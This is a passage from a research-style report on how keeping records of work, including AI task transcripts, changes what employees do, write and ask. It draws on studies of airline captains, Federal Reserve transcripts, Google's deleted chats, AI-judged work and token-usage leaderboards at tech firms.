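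Operators attributed the curtain's benefits in roughly equal measure to fixing small problems on the spot, trying out new methods, and having fewer interruptions from passers-by. The last of these has little to do with monitoring, and a handler who works alone at a screen would gain nothing from it.

Throughout the experiment, the factory's computers kept counting devices and defects, and engineers followed the figures from their desks. Analysts noticed the higher output after about a month. The curtain hid how operators worked but left their results visible. The experiment is therefore more relevant to transcripts, which store each question and false start on the way to a result, and is not evidence against recording payments and approvals.

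It also shows that records workers fill in themselves can mislead. Operators wrote hourly figures on a whiteboard outside the curtain, smoothing them to match the target. Inside the curtain, they put the real count on computer screens for everyone on the line to see. A manager who relied on the whiteboard could not have known when the line had a bad hour.

### Airline captains and their fuel

*The impact of management practices on employee productivity* (Gosnell, List and Metcalfe, 2020) found large gains among airline captains. The study covered all 335 eligible captains at Virgin Atlantic over eight months in 2014. An earlier version, *A New Approach to an Age-Old Problem* (Gosnell, List and Metcalfe, 2016), describes the three habits it measured: adjusting the fuel load correctly before departure, using no more fuel in the air than planned, and shutting down an engine while taxiing to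 the gate.

The researchers told every captain about the measurement and divided them at random into four groups.

| Group | What captains received besides the announcement |
|---|---|
| Control | Nothing |
| Information | A monthly letter with their own results |
| Targets | The letter, and personal targets 25% above their earlier level |
| Charity | The letter and targets, and £10 to a charity of their choice for each target met |

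Captains in the control group also improved, flying and taxiing efficiently nearly 50% more often than before. The study attributes savings of 6.8 million kilograms of fuel, worth $5.37 million, to the announcement that captains were being measured. The letters, targets and donations together saved another 266,000 to 704,000 kilograms, or 4% to 10% of that amount. Targets helped more than information alone, and adding donations to the targets had no clear further effect.

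The figure for the announcement is less certain than those for the letters and targets. Company policy did not allow the researchers to keep any captains unaware of the study, so they could only compare captains' behaviour before and after the announcement. They found no upward trend beforehand, which makes a coincidence less likely. But the announcement also told captains that the airline cared about fuel, and Gosnell and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain the improvement. The improvement remained considerable after the experiment ended.

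The insurer would face the same uncertainty, because if it announces that it will record whether handlers open invoices, it also tells them that opening invoices matters. A memo saying so might have much of the same effect without a record.

Captains in the charity group reported job satisfaction 6.5% higher than those in the control group. The researchers monitored both groups, so the difference doesn't show that captains enjoyed being monitored.

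### Why some gained and others lost

The behaviour recorded for the captains was close to the result the airline wanted, because shutting down an engine directly saves fuel. At the factory, the working methods that managers wanted to see were slower than the ones that met their targets, so operators lost time when they used the approved methods to appear obedient.

The captains also had less to fear than the factory operators, who expected a reprimand if someone caught them using their own methods. The researchers promised the captains anonymity, assured them that the study would not affect their pay or careers, and wrote in bold type that it was not a step towards a league table. The captains also had easy improvements to make, especially in taxiing, whereas the operators had already found their improvements and needed permission to use them.

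These explanations fit the results, but the experiments can't separate them. The captains and the factory operators differed in pay, training, country and how much freedom they had, and no study changed one of these while keeping the rest the same. The call centre results point to another likely factor, whether people think their employer treats them fairly.

An insurer could still use them as questions to ask before it starts recording something. Opening an invoice is a fairly good sign that a handler checked it, but a switched-off engine is a better sign of saved fuel. A handler can open the file, leave it behind another window and approve the payment. She has a reason to do this if her manager also counts how many claims she settles in an hour.

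### When an AI judges the work

An employer with thousands of task records can't pay people to read them all, so it may have an AI model read them. Almog and colleagues tested whether people work differently when an AI model will judge their work. In November 2024, they paid 208 people online to write captions for 20 pictures. They told about half that a graduate student would judge the captions, and the rest that ChatGPT would. In both groups, a caption among the best 30% for its picture earned an extra dollar.

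| | Expecting a person | Expecting ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 229 characters | 251 characters |
| Average time per caption | 94 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Captions with pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| ChatGPT's average grade, out of 9 | 6.32 | 6.05 |
| Graduate students' average grade, out of 9 | 4.97 | 5.07 |

People who expected an AI judge wrote more in less time and pasted text about twice as often. Pasting suggests, but doesn't prove, that they had outside help, possibly from a chatbot. It is less clear whether their captions were worse. ChatGPT gave lower grades to the people who expected ChatGPT to judge them, while the graduate students gave them slightly higher grades.

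The students' preference seems to come from length and pasted text, since they liked longer captions and graded pasted ones higher. Among captions of the same length, both kinds of judge preferred those written for a person, by 12% to 21% of a standard deviation. But the choice of judge also changed how much people wrote, so people who wrote captions of the same length for different judges may differ in other ways. The loss of quality is therefore less certain than the changes in length and pasting.

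One possible reason for the difference is that praise from a person means more. On a five-point scale, people rated their happiness with a high score at 4.41 if it came from a human judge and 4.09 if it came from ChatGPT. The employer's reason for choosing the AI is price, since the AI grading cost $11.67 and the human grading $6,480.

Everyone in this experiment expected their work to be judged, so it measures the effect of who reads the work, not the effect of keeping a record of it. The experiment also lasted just over an hour, and people may think differently of AI judges now than they did in 2024. Still, if the insurer used a model to score the reasons handlers write for their approvals, it should expect those reasons to be longer and more of them to be pasted. An auditor would then have more text to read and might learn less from it.

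### What carries over to task records

Two findings probably apply to the insurer: recording a particular behaviour can change it, at least in some people, but doesn't reliably improve overall performance. Some extra stress is also likely. The size of these effects is much less likely to apply, because most of the studies looked at people who were watched live or whose output was counted.

The factory operators could see a manager coming and change their method in time, but a handler whose conversation is stored in a task record gets no warning when someone later reads it. She might forget the recording more easily than she would a manager on the floor, or she might be cautious all day. Few studies in this research separate these two possibilities, and they hardly examine what people leave out of text that someone else will keep.

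In the studies that Siegel and colleagues combined, workers always reported their own job satisfaction and usually their own stress. Self-reports are a reasonable way to measure feelings, but in some studies workers also reported how much they were monitored. Unhappy workers may notice or remember more monitoring, which would make reported monitoring correlate with unhappiness even if monitoring had no effect on how they felt.

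The insurer could learn more from a trial of its own. It could send all its teams the same memo about why invoices matter, but record opened invoices in only half of them, chosen at random. It should then compare payments with their invoices, because the number of invoices opened would show only that handlers had responded to being recorded. It could also use an anonymous survey to measure stress, and track how long handlers take to return claimants' calls to see whether unrecorded work had suffered.

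Such a trial needs a lot of payments because errors are rare. Suppose 1% of payments are wrong and the insurer hopes to halve that. The usual formula for comparing two proportions, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level, gives the number of payments needed in each group:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.01 \times 0.99 + 0.005 \times 0.995)}{(0.01 - 0.005)^2} \approx 4{,}700$$

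The real number would be higher, because a few handlers or teams may make most of the errors. An insurer that tests the new record for a month in one small office will probably learn only whether people opened more invoices.

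## How people change what they write and say when it is kept

The insurer can count opened invoices, but it is much harder to measure how often handlers decide not to ask questions like the one about gradual damage, because unasked questions leave no record. The studies of performance and stress are little help with this.

Suppose the handler learns that the insurer keeps her conversations with the agent and that a manager may search them. She might read the policy first, then ask a better question or none at all. She might guess instead of asking, which is self-censorship, or phone a friend in another department, which is a change of channel. In each case, her original question is missing from the record. Reading the policy or phoning the friend may well help her understand the clause, but if she guesses, she takes the same misunderstanding into the next claim.

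### Anticipatory conformity

In her 1988 book *In the Age of the Smart Machine*, the social psychologist Shoshana Zuboff used the term "anticipatory conformity" for what people do when they expect a computer system to expose their conduct. They deliberately adjust to what they think their superiors want before anyone asks them to, either to avoid punishment or to blend in. For example, a handler might stop asking about policy wording because she imagines a manager reading the thread, even if no manager ever reads it.

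According to Shoshana Zuboff's website, the research behind the book consisted of multi-year studies of offices, factories and other workplaces that had recently moved to computer-based work. One was a large pharmaceutical company, which she calls DrugCorp. Its staff used computer conferences, which were written discussions that people could join from their own terminals and reread later, much like a modern chat channel. They solved work problems there, but they also joked and talked frankly about the company. After managers began reading the conferences and objecting to some of what they found, contributors became much more guarded.

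This is close to the handler's situation, because the staff had been treating stored text as if it were talk. But it describes only one company, with no comparison to a similar company where managers left the conferences alone. The managers also complained about what they read, so nobody can tell whether reading without complaining would have had the same effect.

### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

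The best evidence comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. Its members are the seven governors of the Federal Reserve Board and the twelve presidents of the regional Federal Reserve banks. From the 1970s, staff taped the meetings to help them write the minutes, and members believed the recordings were erased afterwards. Staff did record over the tapes, but first they typed almost word-for-word transcripts and kept copies.

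Most members learned this in October 1993, when a congressman was pressing the Fed to be more open. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after five years, and members could expect their future remarks to be published on the same terms. Alan Greenspan, the chairman, had warned Congress that members could not try out half-formed ideas if they had to worry about publication. He feared that the public record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

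*Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017) uses the committee's transcripts to test how publishing them affects discussion. Members had not chosen publication, and most did not expect it. The older transcripts show how members spoke when they thought nobody outside would read their words.

The researchers expected two effects. A member whose reputation depends on a transcript has more reason to study the economy before the meeting, which they call discipline. The same member may also avoid saying anything that could look foolish later, which they call conformity. Discipline should be clearest early in the meeting, when members describe the state of the economy, because they have weeks to prepare for this. Conformity should be clearest later, when members respond to the chairman's policy proposal with much less preparation.

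The researchers measured the changes by counting words, statements, questions and numbers. They also used a program that groups words into 40 topics based on which ones tend to occur together. This let them estimate how much of a member's speech was about a given topic, such as data, and how much it overlapped with what colleagues discussed.

They compared the four years before November 1993 with the four years after. In the later period, members spoke 30% more words in the policy discussion and cited 45% more numbers, but they made 16% fewer statements and asked 29% fewer questions. The meetings had become more like a series of prepared speeches.

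Other things could have caused these average changes. The economy had changed, and central banking may have been growing more technical everywhere. After 1993 the Fed also began to edit the transcripts lightly, which could have removed short interjections.

### Newcomers and veterans

Hansen and his co-authors therefore compared members with different amounts of experience. A veteran's reputation is largely settled, while outsiders are still forming an opinion of a newcomer, so publication should affect newcomers more. The comparison uses this equation:

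$$y_{it} = \alpha_i + \delta_t + \eta E_{it} + \phi\,(T_t \times E_{it}) + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $y_{it}$ is a measure such as the number of questions member $i$ asked at meeting $t$. The term $\alpha_i$ is that member's usual level, and $\delta_t$ covers anything that affected everyone at the meeting, such as a recession. $E_{it}$ is the member's years of experience in the Federal Reserve system, $\eta$ is the ordinary effect of experience, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is what remains unexplained. $T_t$ is 0 before the change and 1 after it, so $\phi$ measures how much the response to publication depended on experience.

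For questions in the policy discussion, $\phi$ is 0.026. The change for a newcomer therefore differs from the change for a colleague with 20 more years in the system by 20 × 0.026, or about half a question per meeting. The table gives the newcomer's change relative to the colleague's.

| Discussion | Measure | Relative change for the newcomer | As a share of the earlier average |
|---|---|---|---|
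| Economy | Numbers cited | 4.2 more | +48% |
| Economy | Share of speech about data | 0.8 percentage points more | +24% |
| Policy | Statements | 1.6 fewer | −34% |
| Policy | Questions | 0.5 fewer | −52% |
| Policy | Numbers cited | 1.6 more | +78% |
| Policy | Predicted chance of not voicing dissent | 3 percentage points higher | +3.5% |

Some of the published percentages look too large, so the counts are safer to rely on. The study gives an earlier average of 6.31 statements per member in the policy discussion, and 1.6 fewer would be a fall of about 26%, not the published 34%.

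In the economic discussion, newcomers also raised a wider range of topics and overlapped less with their colleagues. This is consistent with better preparation, although quoting figures is also an easy way to seem prepared. In the policy discussion, they kept to fewer topics.

As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis on earlier meetings as if the change had happened in October 1990. A false date should produce no effects, and this one produced hardly any clear ones. But the estimated effect on how many numbers were cited in the economic discussion was about as large as with the real date, though too imprecise to be statistically significant. The finding of 4.2 extra numbers is therefore less secure than it seems. The other signs of heavier data use did not appear under the false date.

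The evidence on dissent is weaker than the evidence for the fall in questions and statements, which were counted directly. The rise of 3 percentage points comes from a model that predicts disagreement from the topics a member discussed. When the researchers used another economist's measure of dissent, based on reading the transcripts, the difference between newcomers and veterans was in the same direction but not statistically significant.

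To weigh discipline against conformity, Hansen and colleagues measured how much the topics each member raised reappeared in what others said later. Newcomers gained influence relative to veterans. Their influence on what Greenspan discussed at the following meeting rose by 2% to 12%, depending on how the researchers measured similarity. The researchers conclude that the gain from better preparation was at least as large as the loss from conformity. This seems fair for the ideas that members voiced, but the measure can't capture ideas that nobody voiced, which were the ones Greenspan was afraid of losing.

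The comparison also leaves out any change that newcomers and veterans shared. If publication made all 19 members equally cautious, $\delta_t$ would absorb that effect. The study is good evidence that publication changed newcomers more than veterans, but weaker evidence of how much it changed the committee as a whole.

### Disagreement outside the meeting

Members who became careful in the meeting could still speak freely elsewhere. Calomiris (2020) argues that the committee now settles potentially embarrassing disagreements before it meets, so they no longer appear as conflicting votes. His figures for 1957 to 2013 imply that governors cast 204 dissenting votes up to 1993 and four in the next twenty years. The regional presidents' dissents fell much less, from about 4.6 to 3.6 a year.

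Governors work in the same buildings as the chairman, who used to visit them individually before meetings. Presidents are spread across the country and have fewer chances to talk with him privately. The transcript study's main results became stronger when it excluded the governors. A plausible explanation for both patterns is that governors could raise disagreements with the chairman in private, while presidents had to change what they said in meetings.

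This remains a guess. The committee had published its votes long before 1993, so the transcripts may explain little of the governors' silence. The governors may also have agreed with the chairman more often, or found it harder to oppose him.

### Google's unsaved chats

Google's internal chat system let employees leave a conversation's history off, and Google then deleted the messages after 24 hours. In an antitrust case about Google's search engine, the US Justice Department alleged that the company had taught employees that such chats were better than email because it did not retain them in the same way. The department also alleged that Google knew employees used these chats for sensitive topics, and that Google kept deleting the messages until February 2023, when the lawsuit was already under way.

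In a separate case over Google's app store, a federal judge in California concluded that Google had failed to take reasonable steps to preserve the chats and had intended to keep them from being used in the lawsuit (Donato, 2023, *In re Google Play Store Antitrust Litigation*). The judge also found that people had used chat to discuss substantive business. About 360 employees were under instructions to preserve evidence, according to *Ephemeral Messaging and Permanent Consequences*, a summary by the law firm Winston & Strawn. Google could have saved all their chats automatically, but it let each employee decide which ones to keep.

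Edelman's *Google Discovery Violations in Epic Games v. Google* quotes the plaintiffs' claim that employees, including leaders, routinely moved from rooms that saved messages to chats that didn't when they wanted to discuss something sensitive. In December 2023, Donato called Google's conduct "a frontal assault on the fair administration of justice", according to GigaLaw's *Judge Vows to Investigate Google for Deleting Evidence* (2023). The judge in the search case declined to impose sanctions in 2024, though he too criticised how far Google had gone to avoid leaving a paper trail.

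For the most part, the employees went on discussing sensitive matters but moved to a channel the company did not save. Someone reading only the saved messages could not have told whether they had stopped these discussions or moved them. The lawyers found out because some chats survived and witnesses had to testify. The insurer would also need a source outside its own record to learn where its handlers take their questions, just as an auditor needs the bank's statement to find a payment that no agent logged.

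The rulings can't show how much conversation moved, because nobody can count deleted chats and there was no comparable group of employees without the option. The judges were deciding whether Google had met its legal duties, not how saving messages affects candour. Google's incentives also differed from the insurer's, because Google stood to gain from the missing messages and set the rules that deleted them. The insurer wants a complete record, though its handlers may not want to appear in it.

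### Accountability capture

Chappidi and colleagues extended Agre's argument to records kept for accountability, and they call the process "accountability capture". Like Agre, they divide it into five stages: an organisation studies the work, breaks it into units that a computer can track, requires people to work in those units, installs the recording system, and then analyses and reuses the results. When people adapt to the recording, the organisation may change it in turn.

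Some employers measured office attendance by counting the days on which staff tapped a badge at the entrance. Employees responded with "coffee badging", which means tapping in, staying briefly and leaving. Amazon responded by redefining a visit as at least two hours, which requires more tracking because the employer must also record when people leave.

For their survey, the researchers used an online platform to recruit 100 people who worked with algorithmic systems or managed them. Most had five years' experience or less.

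| Statement about record-keeping | Respondents |
|---|---|
| It produced changes in the organisation | 58% |
| Employees changed their behaviour after it began | 22% |
| Employees tried to push back against it or evade it | 23% |
| The organisation used records to monitor or improve staff performance | 47% |
| Possible reuse of the data was a concern | 18% |

Many of the 22% described an improvement. One respondent wrote that employees "became more serious about the need for documenting what is relevant". Others described colleagues who became depressed or less active, and one mentioned an "Orwellian feeling". In one organisation, people changed large amounts of information to fit their performance targets and changed it back after the audit. An append-only list of changes, like the one for claim 7731, would show both sets of changes, but it would not show a question that a handler never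 typed.

The percentages are shares of respondents, so 22% does not mean that about a fifth of employees changed what they did. Respondents were also describing other people, and while they could easily see fuller documentation, a colleague who evades a record usually tries to hide it, so the 23% may be too low. The survey covered many kinds of records about algorithmic systems, from error logs to customer data, and only some of them contained workers' own words.

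The last two rows matter most to the handler. Nearly half the respondents said their organisation used such records to assess staff performance, yet fewer than a fifth were worried about reuse. An insurer that keeps transcripts to check its agents could start using them to judge its handlers without anyone there seeing it as a new decision.

### Workers who can't easily object

Domestic workers in homes with cameras and smart speakers often cannot avoid being recorded, whereas a claims handler can close the chat window and pick up a phone. *Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox* (Albayaydh, Flechais and Zhao, 2026) compares interviews held in Jordan in 2022 and 2025. The 30 people interviewed in 2022 included eight domestic workers. The 28 interviewed in 2025 included seven, four of whom had taken part before.

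In 2022, some workers voiced discomfort with the monitoring, questioned it or tried to negotiate over it. By 2025, open objections were rarer. Workers said they avoided anything an employer might misinterpret and stayed aware of the devices all day. One activist told the researchers that "what appears as acceptance is often survival". Many domestic workers in Jordan are migrants who cannot change employers or leave the country without their employer's written approval, so the researchers warn against reading their adaptation as consent.

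This looks like anticipatory conformity developing over time, but the interviews can't establish what caused it. Between the two rounds, households installed more connected devices and Jordan passed a data-protection law. The law didn't mention cameras at home, and some employers took that as permission to use them. Three of the seven workers in the second round were also new to the study, so part of the difference may come from who was interviewed.

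For *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (2026), He, Lei and colleagues interviewed 18 domestic workers in the UK. One said that under constant monitoring "you start to act for the camera, not for yourself". She had also come across a previous worker's name, still stored in an employer's smart speaker, and wondered what the system would keep about her. Like the committee members in 1993, she learned from an old record that her own words might be kept.

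Many of the 18 also saw advantages in recording. It could show that they had done their work well, or settle a dispute when a child remembered an event differently. The handler might likewise value the entry showing that her approval screen displayed the wrong amount. The interviews are mostly about cameras, so they cover how people move and behave more than what they write.

### What this means for the handler's question

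Each study suggests something different about what the handler would do if she knew that someone might later read her question about gradual damage.

| Evidence | What she might do | Does it establish cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Look up more beforehand and ask less, especially if she is new | Largely, for newcomers compared with veterans |
| DrugCorp | Ask only what she would be happy for a manager to read | No, one company without a comparison |
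| Google | Ask a colleague in a call or a chat that nobody saves | No, the courts ruled on legal duties |
| Practitioner survey | Write fuller reasons for her decisions, or tidy the record before an audit | No, second-hand reports |
| Domestic workers | Keep quiet and try to look competent | No, small sets of interviews |

Only the Federal Reserve study can support a causal claim, and its setting differs greatly from claims handling. The committee's members were senior officials, and what changed for them was that their words were published under their own names. The handler's record might be read only by her employer and perhaps a court, which is a smaller audience, but her employer can dismiss her. The committee also knew when its words would become public, while the handler doesn't know whether anyone will read hers.

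The handler types her question to the agent in the middle of a claim, with a customer waiting. So her chat is more like the policy discussion, where newcomers asked fewer questions, than the economic one, for which they had weeks to prepare. If recording affects her similarly, the insurer should expect less of the committee's benefit from preparation and more of its loss of candour. New handlers, who have the most to ask, would probably be the first to ask less. However, asking a program may feel less embarrassing than asking a room full of colleagues. None of these studies tested that, and how workers behave when colleagues can see that they use AI is a separate question.

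Better preparation is also easier for a manager to see than lost candour. It shows up in the record as well-phrased questions and fuller reasons, whereas lost candour shows up as fewer questions, which looks like competence. Suppose handlers asked the agent 100 questions a month about policy wording before the insurer announced that it kept them, and 70 afterwards. The record would be the same whether handlers now answered the other 30 by reading the policy or by guessing.

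The insurer could learn more by running a trial like the one suggested for opened invoices and comparing teams' decisions on claims that depend on the clauses people have stopped asking about. If the recorded teams made more errors than the others, that would suggest handlers are guessing. If the error rates were the same, handlers would probably be finding the answers somewhere, and the insurer would have to ask them where.

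## How workers use AI when their use is visible

A task record shows how much a handler relies on the agent as well as what she asks it. The insurer can see how many tasks she gives it and how often she accepts the amounts it proposes. She has a reason to use the agent less if she thinks her manager sees heavy use as laziness, and to use it more if she thinks the manager wants more AI use. Either change may make her work worse.

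### Blurred pictures and an AI adviser

In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), Almog tested whether people follow an AI's advice less when someone who can affect their pay sees them following it. In July 2025 he hired 450 US freelancers through Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work. Each sorted 50 blurred pictures into 16 categories, such as bear, oven and truck. After each choice, the worker saw an AI's answer and could switch to it if it was different. Almog truthfully told the workers that the AI was right 85% of the time.

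The job paid $10. The workers knew that 30% of them would get an offer to do it again for $20, and that a human-resources specialist's scores would help determine who got the offer. Almog randomly varied what the specialist could see, and told the workers.

| Group | Workers | What the specialist saw |
|---|---|---|
| Private | 150 | Final accuracy |
| Public | 150 | Final accuracy, and how often the worker switched to the AI's answer |
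| Public with reassurance | 149 | The same, plus an assurance that all the workers had good track records |

All three groups knew that the specialist had to judge only how accurate they were likely to be if they repeated the task with the same AI. The reassurance made no difference, so the results below combine the two public groups.

| Measure | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all pictures | 30.5% | 26.2% |
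| Switched, when the AI disagreed | 64% | 56% |
| Correct first answers | 55.3% | 56.1% (no clear difference) |
| Correct final answers | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Workers who did better than the AI alone | 24.7% | 18.5% |

The public groups spent about two seconds longer on each first answer, but this didn't make them more accurate. They also didn't get better at spotting bad advice. Almog checked this by cancelling 14% of the private group's switches at random. The private group's average gain from the AI's help fell from 23.8 percentage points to 20.4, almost the same as the public groups' 20.3.

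The software recorded every switch in all three groups, so this experiment, like the one with captions, measures the effect of who reads the record rather than the effect of recording.

A worker who switched often also showed that many of her first answers differed from the AI's, and so were probably wrong. Some workers may have wanted to hide their poor guesses more than their use of AI, and the experiment can't separate these motives. Almog expects larger effects in ordinary workplaces, where employees are less sure what their managers are judging. That seems plausible where people look down on AI use, but an employer that encourages it could get the opposite effect.

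### What the workers feared

After the last picture, workers chose one sentence for public feedback that future employers might read. They could choose praise for their effort, their skill or their confidence in their own judgement. Almog told the public groups that the feedback would also show whether they had used the AI more than average. In those groups, 25.8% chose the praise for confidence, compared with 11.9% in the private group. He concludes that workers fear heavy AI use will look like a lack of confidence in their own judgement.

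Effort remained the most popular choice in both. The instructions also reminded the public groups that heavy AI use might worry employers, so the experiment may have created some of the concern it measured. But a later questionnaire supports Almog's reading. The 284 workers who answered it rated confidence the least important of the three qualities in general, but the most important for work with AI.

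Their fear had some basis. Almog asked 93 workers from the public groups who had returned for the second job to score 20 other workers based on their accuracy and AI use. Evaluators had a reason to judge carefully because they could earn more if the people they scored highly did well. Each percentage point of accuracy raised a score by about one point, and each percentage point of AI use lowered it by 0.36. Relying on the AI for three more pictures lowered a worker's score slightly more than one wrong answer did. AI use clearly affected the scores given by 70 evaluators, and 69 of them penalised it.

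These evaluators were fellow workers, so their scores don't show that the specialist did the same. The penalty may have been partly reasonable, because if two workers reach the same final accuracy, the one who switched less probably needed less help, although both would have had the same AI in the second job.

### Rankings that rewarded use

In 2026, some technology companies gave staff a reason to use AI as much as possible. Munis (2026), in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*, describes Claudeonomics, a dashboard named after Anthropic's Claude models. It ranked Meta's more than 85,000 employees by how many tokens, or units of text, AI models processed for them, and it showed the top 250 with titles such as "Token Legend". Employees used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. Meta had separately told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in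 2026.

Running up tokens to look productive became known as tokenmaxxing. In *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely quotes unnamed engineers at several companies who describe it. Those at Meta told him that many developers ran agents that used huge numbers of tokens for little result, and that people at the top of the ranking produced throwaway work. Colleagues could see this by opening the recorded prompts, but the ranking showed only token totals.

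The most detailed account of padding comes from a Microsoft engineer who asked an AI questions that the documentation already answered, had it build features nobody planned to use, and gave it work that would have been quicker to do by hand. The engineer was fairly new and worried about job security, and did this to avoid appearing to use too little AI. An engineer at Salesforce said many developers there looked up what their colleagues spent on AI and aimed slightly above the average. If enough people do that, the average keeps rising without anyone doing more useful work.

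Amazon had a similar ranking, KiroRank, named after its AI coding tool. According to heise's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*, insiders told the Financial Times that employees had given agents unnecessary tasks to improve their positions. 404 Media, a technology news site, also spoke to employees who admitted cheating. One had done so after managers complained that the employee wasn't using AI enough.

Several reporters found padding at several companies, and some of their sources admitted doing it. But nearly all of these sources are anonymous, and nobody has published an estimate of how much of the total was padding, so Meta's 60 trillion tokens could be mostly useful work or mostly waste.

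### Why the rankings closed

Claudeonomics went down two days after The Information, a technology news site, reported on it. The notice on the dashboard gave the reason as "data from this dashboard being shared externally". Meta told Munis that the employee who built it had taken it down without the company asking. Gergely instead says that Meta abolished the ranking, and guesses that it had recognised the waste.

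Amazon's reasons for closing KiroRank are less consistent. 404 Media reports that Amazon officially said the ranking had achieved its goal of encouraging AI use. Employees suspected that the company closed it because it was easy to cheat and encouraged expensive, wasteful use. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, partly agreed with them. According to heise, he told staff that the ranking was well meant but had raised costs because people inflated their use.

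Amazon described KiroRank as an unofficial test version built by employees, in a statement quoted in Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard*. It said it neither requires teams to use AI nor treats individual use as a measure of performance. But heise reports a target for 80% of Amazon's developers to use AI every week, so employees had some reason to think their use mattered.

Amazon's new measure tracks how regularly developers use AI for meaningful code. It is harder to inflate than a token count, but it still rewards using AI, so a developer who writes a good change by hand gets no credit for it.

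Shopify's case suggests that a visible count of AI use need not lead to much padding. The company renamed its leaderboard a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition, and its head of engineering asks the biggest spenders what they are working on. Gergely thinks these questions would probably expose anyone padding their usage, though his account relies on the executive who runs the scheme.

### Guessing what the reader values

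Almog's freelancers used AI less when someone could see their use, and some Amazon employees used it more. Both were adjusting a recorded quantity towards what they thought its reader wanted. Almog's mathematical model shows how this can reduce accuracy in either direction. Suppose a worker thinks her own answer has probability $p$ of being right, while the AI's has probability $\kappa$. If only accuracy counts, she should switch when $p$ is below $\kappa$. If the reader also cares how often she uses AI, she switches when

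$$p < \kappa - \lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is the penalty she expects for each use, measured in accuracy. The evaluators' scores imply a penalty of about 0.36. With an AI that is right 85% of the time, a worker who expected that penalty would keep any answer she thought at least 49% likely to be right. If she expected a reward of 0.10 instead, $\lambda$ would be −0.10 and the cutoff would rise to 95%. She would then give up an answer she was 90% sure of for one that was only 85% likely to be right.

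Padding adds useless tasks instead of changing an answer, but the motive is the same. Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, connects padding with Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

Employers can't easily remove this motive by telling workers what they will be judged on, because people seem to infer what matters partly from what the reader of a record can see. The workers in Almog's study knew that the specialist had been told to consider only future accuracy. Amazon told staff that token use would not affect their reviews, but Roytburg reports that several still worried that managers were watching.

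In the claims department, the corresponding figure would be how often handlers accept the agent's proposed amount. A handler who wanted to look independent might change correct amounts, while one whose manager was enthusiastic about AI might accept a proposed 4,200 euros without opening the invoice.

### Hidden use and unapproved tools

Surveys suggest that many people don't tell their employers when they use AI, but the figures vary widely with the question. The largest survey, University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), covered more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries. Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* summarises one result as 57% of employees hiding their use and presenting AI-generated work as their own. HCAMag's *Workers admit to hiding use of AI in their work* describes the same 57% more loosely,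 as people who were not open about their use or avoided revealing it. Someone who never mentioned using a chatbot might fit only the second description.

The survey ran from November 2024 to January 2025, when fewer workplaces had clear rules about AI. Only 58% of the employees used AI regularly at work, so the 57% is presumably a share of those users. KPMG sells advice on managing AI, although university researchers led the study.

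| Who ran the survey | Finding | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| University of Melbourne and KPMG | 57% hide their AI use | One figure combines several kinds of concealment |
| Deloitte, a consultancy | Almost one in ten UK workers have used a tool their employer has banned or would disapprove of | Workers must guess what their employer would disapprove of, and Deloitte sells AI advice |
| Apparently PagerDuty, a software company | Two-thirds of office workers secretly use banned tools | A vendor's headline figure, about seven times Deloitte's |

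*UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports the Deloitte result, and *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports the last one. The two surveys covered different groups, which may explain part of the gap. An insurer shouldn't use the higher figure to estimate what its own staff do. People may also conceal their AI use from researchers. Almog cites a study in which people under-reported it even in a university survey, where they had little to lose.

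Younger workers may have more reason to be careful. *Only 18% of Gen Z workers want to build AI skills* (Lin, 2026) reports a survey of more than 1,800 US white-collar workers by Seramount, a workplace research and advisory firm. Among workers aged 29 or under, 58% said they used AI in their jobs, compared with 67% of Generation X. Younger workers may use AI less, or they may be less willing to admit it.

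An employer's records can include AI use that a worker hides from her manager. If a claims handler uses the insurer's own agent without telling anyone, the software still stores her task. But if she pastes a policy clause into a chatbot on her phone, the insurer has no record of her question or the answer she relied on. *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) found that 60% of 1,039 US workers had entered work-related information in AI prompts on private accounts. These workers were recruited on a survey website, and 86% had tried AI at work, so the share among all workers is probably lower.

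### Corrections that might train a replacement

Workers may also hold back knowledge if they think their employer will use it to replace them. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support worker who replaces an AI's unsuitable answer with an approved exception for a customer in hardship. The software logs both answers, and a quality team turns the correction into a model example. The company can then train its next assistant on the pair. If the worker leaves, the company keeps an assistant that has learned from her judgement, and it may be impossible to separate her contribution from everyone else's.

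Workers' knowledge can be valuable. Ekelhart and colleagues cite a study of more than 5,000 support workers whose employer gave them an assistant trained on successful colleagues' conversations. Productivity rose by 15% on average, with the largest gains among beginners. Experienced workers might reasonably question what they gain by teaching such an assistant.

Cullen and colleagues set out the worry as a wage negotiation:

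$$w = \gamma\,\max(\theta - \alpha,\ 0)$$

Here $\theta$ is the value of what the worker produces, $\alpha$ is what the company could produce without her by using an AI trained on earlier records, and $\gamma$ is the share of the difference that she can bargain for. Suppose she produces 100 and can bargain for half. Without the AI she earns 50, but if the company could use it to produce 60 without her, she earns 20. So she has a reason to keep $\alpha$ low by revealing less. In the model, if workers lose nothing by withholding information, they reveal none, and both they and the company end up worse off than if the AI didn't exist.

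There is little evidence that workers withhold knowledge when it could be used to train AI. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* contains no new data and relies on an experiment by Cullen and colleagues, along with research on employees who hide knowledge from one another. Workers in the experiment watched one of two short videos about AI in the workplace, only one of which explained that companies can train AI on recordings of employees' work. Those who saw that video scored 35% higher on an index of unwillingness to share their knowledge, for example by documenting their work or recording a demonstration.

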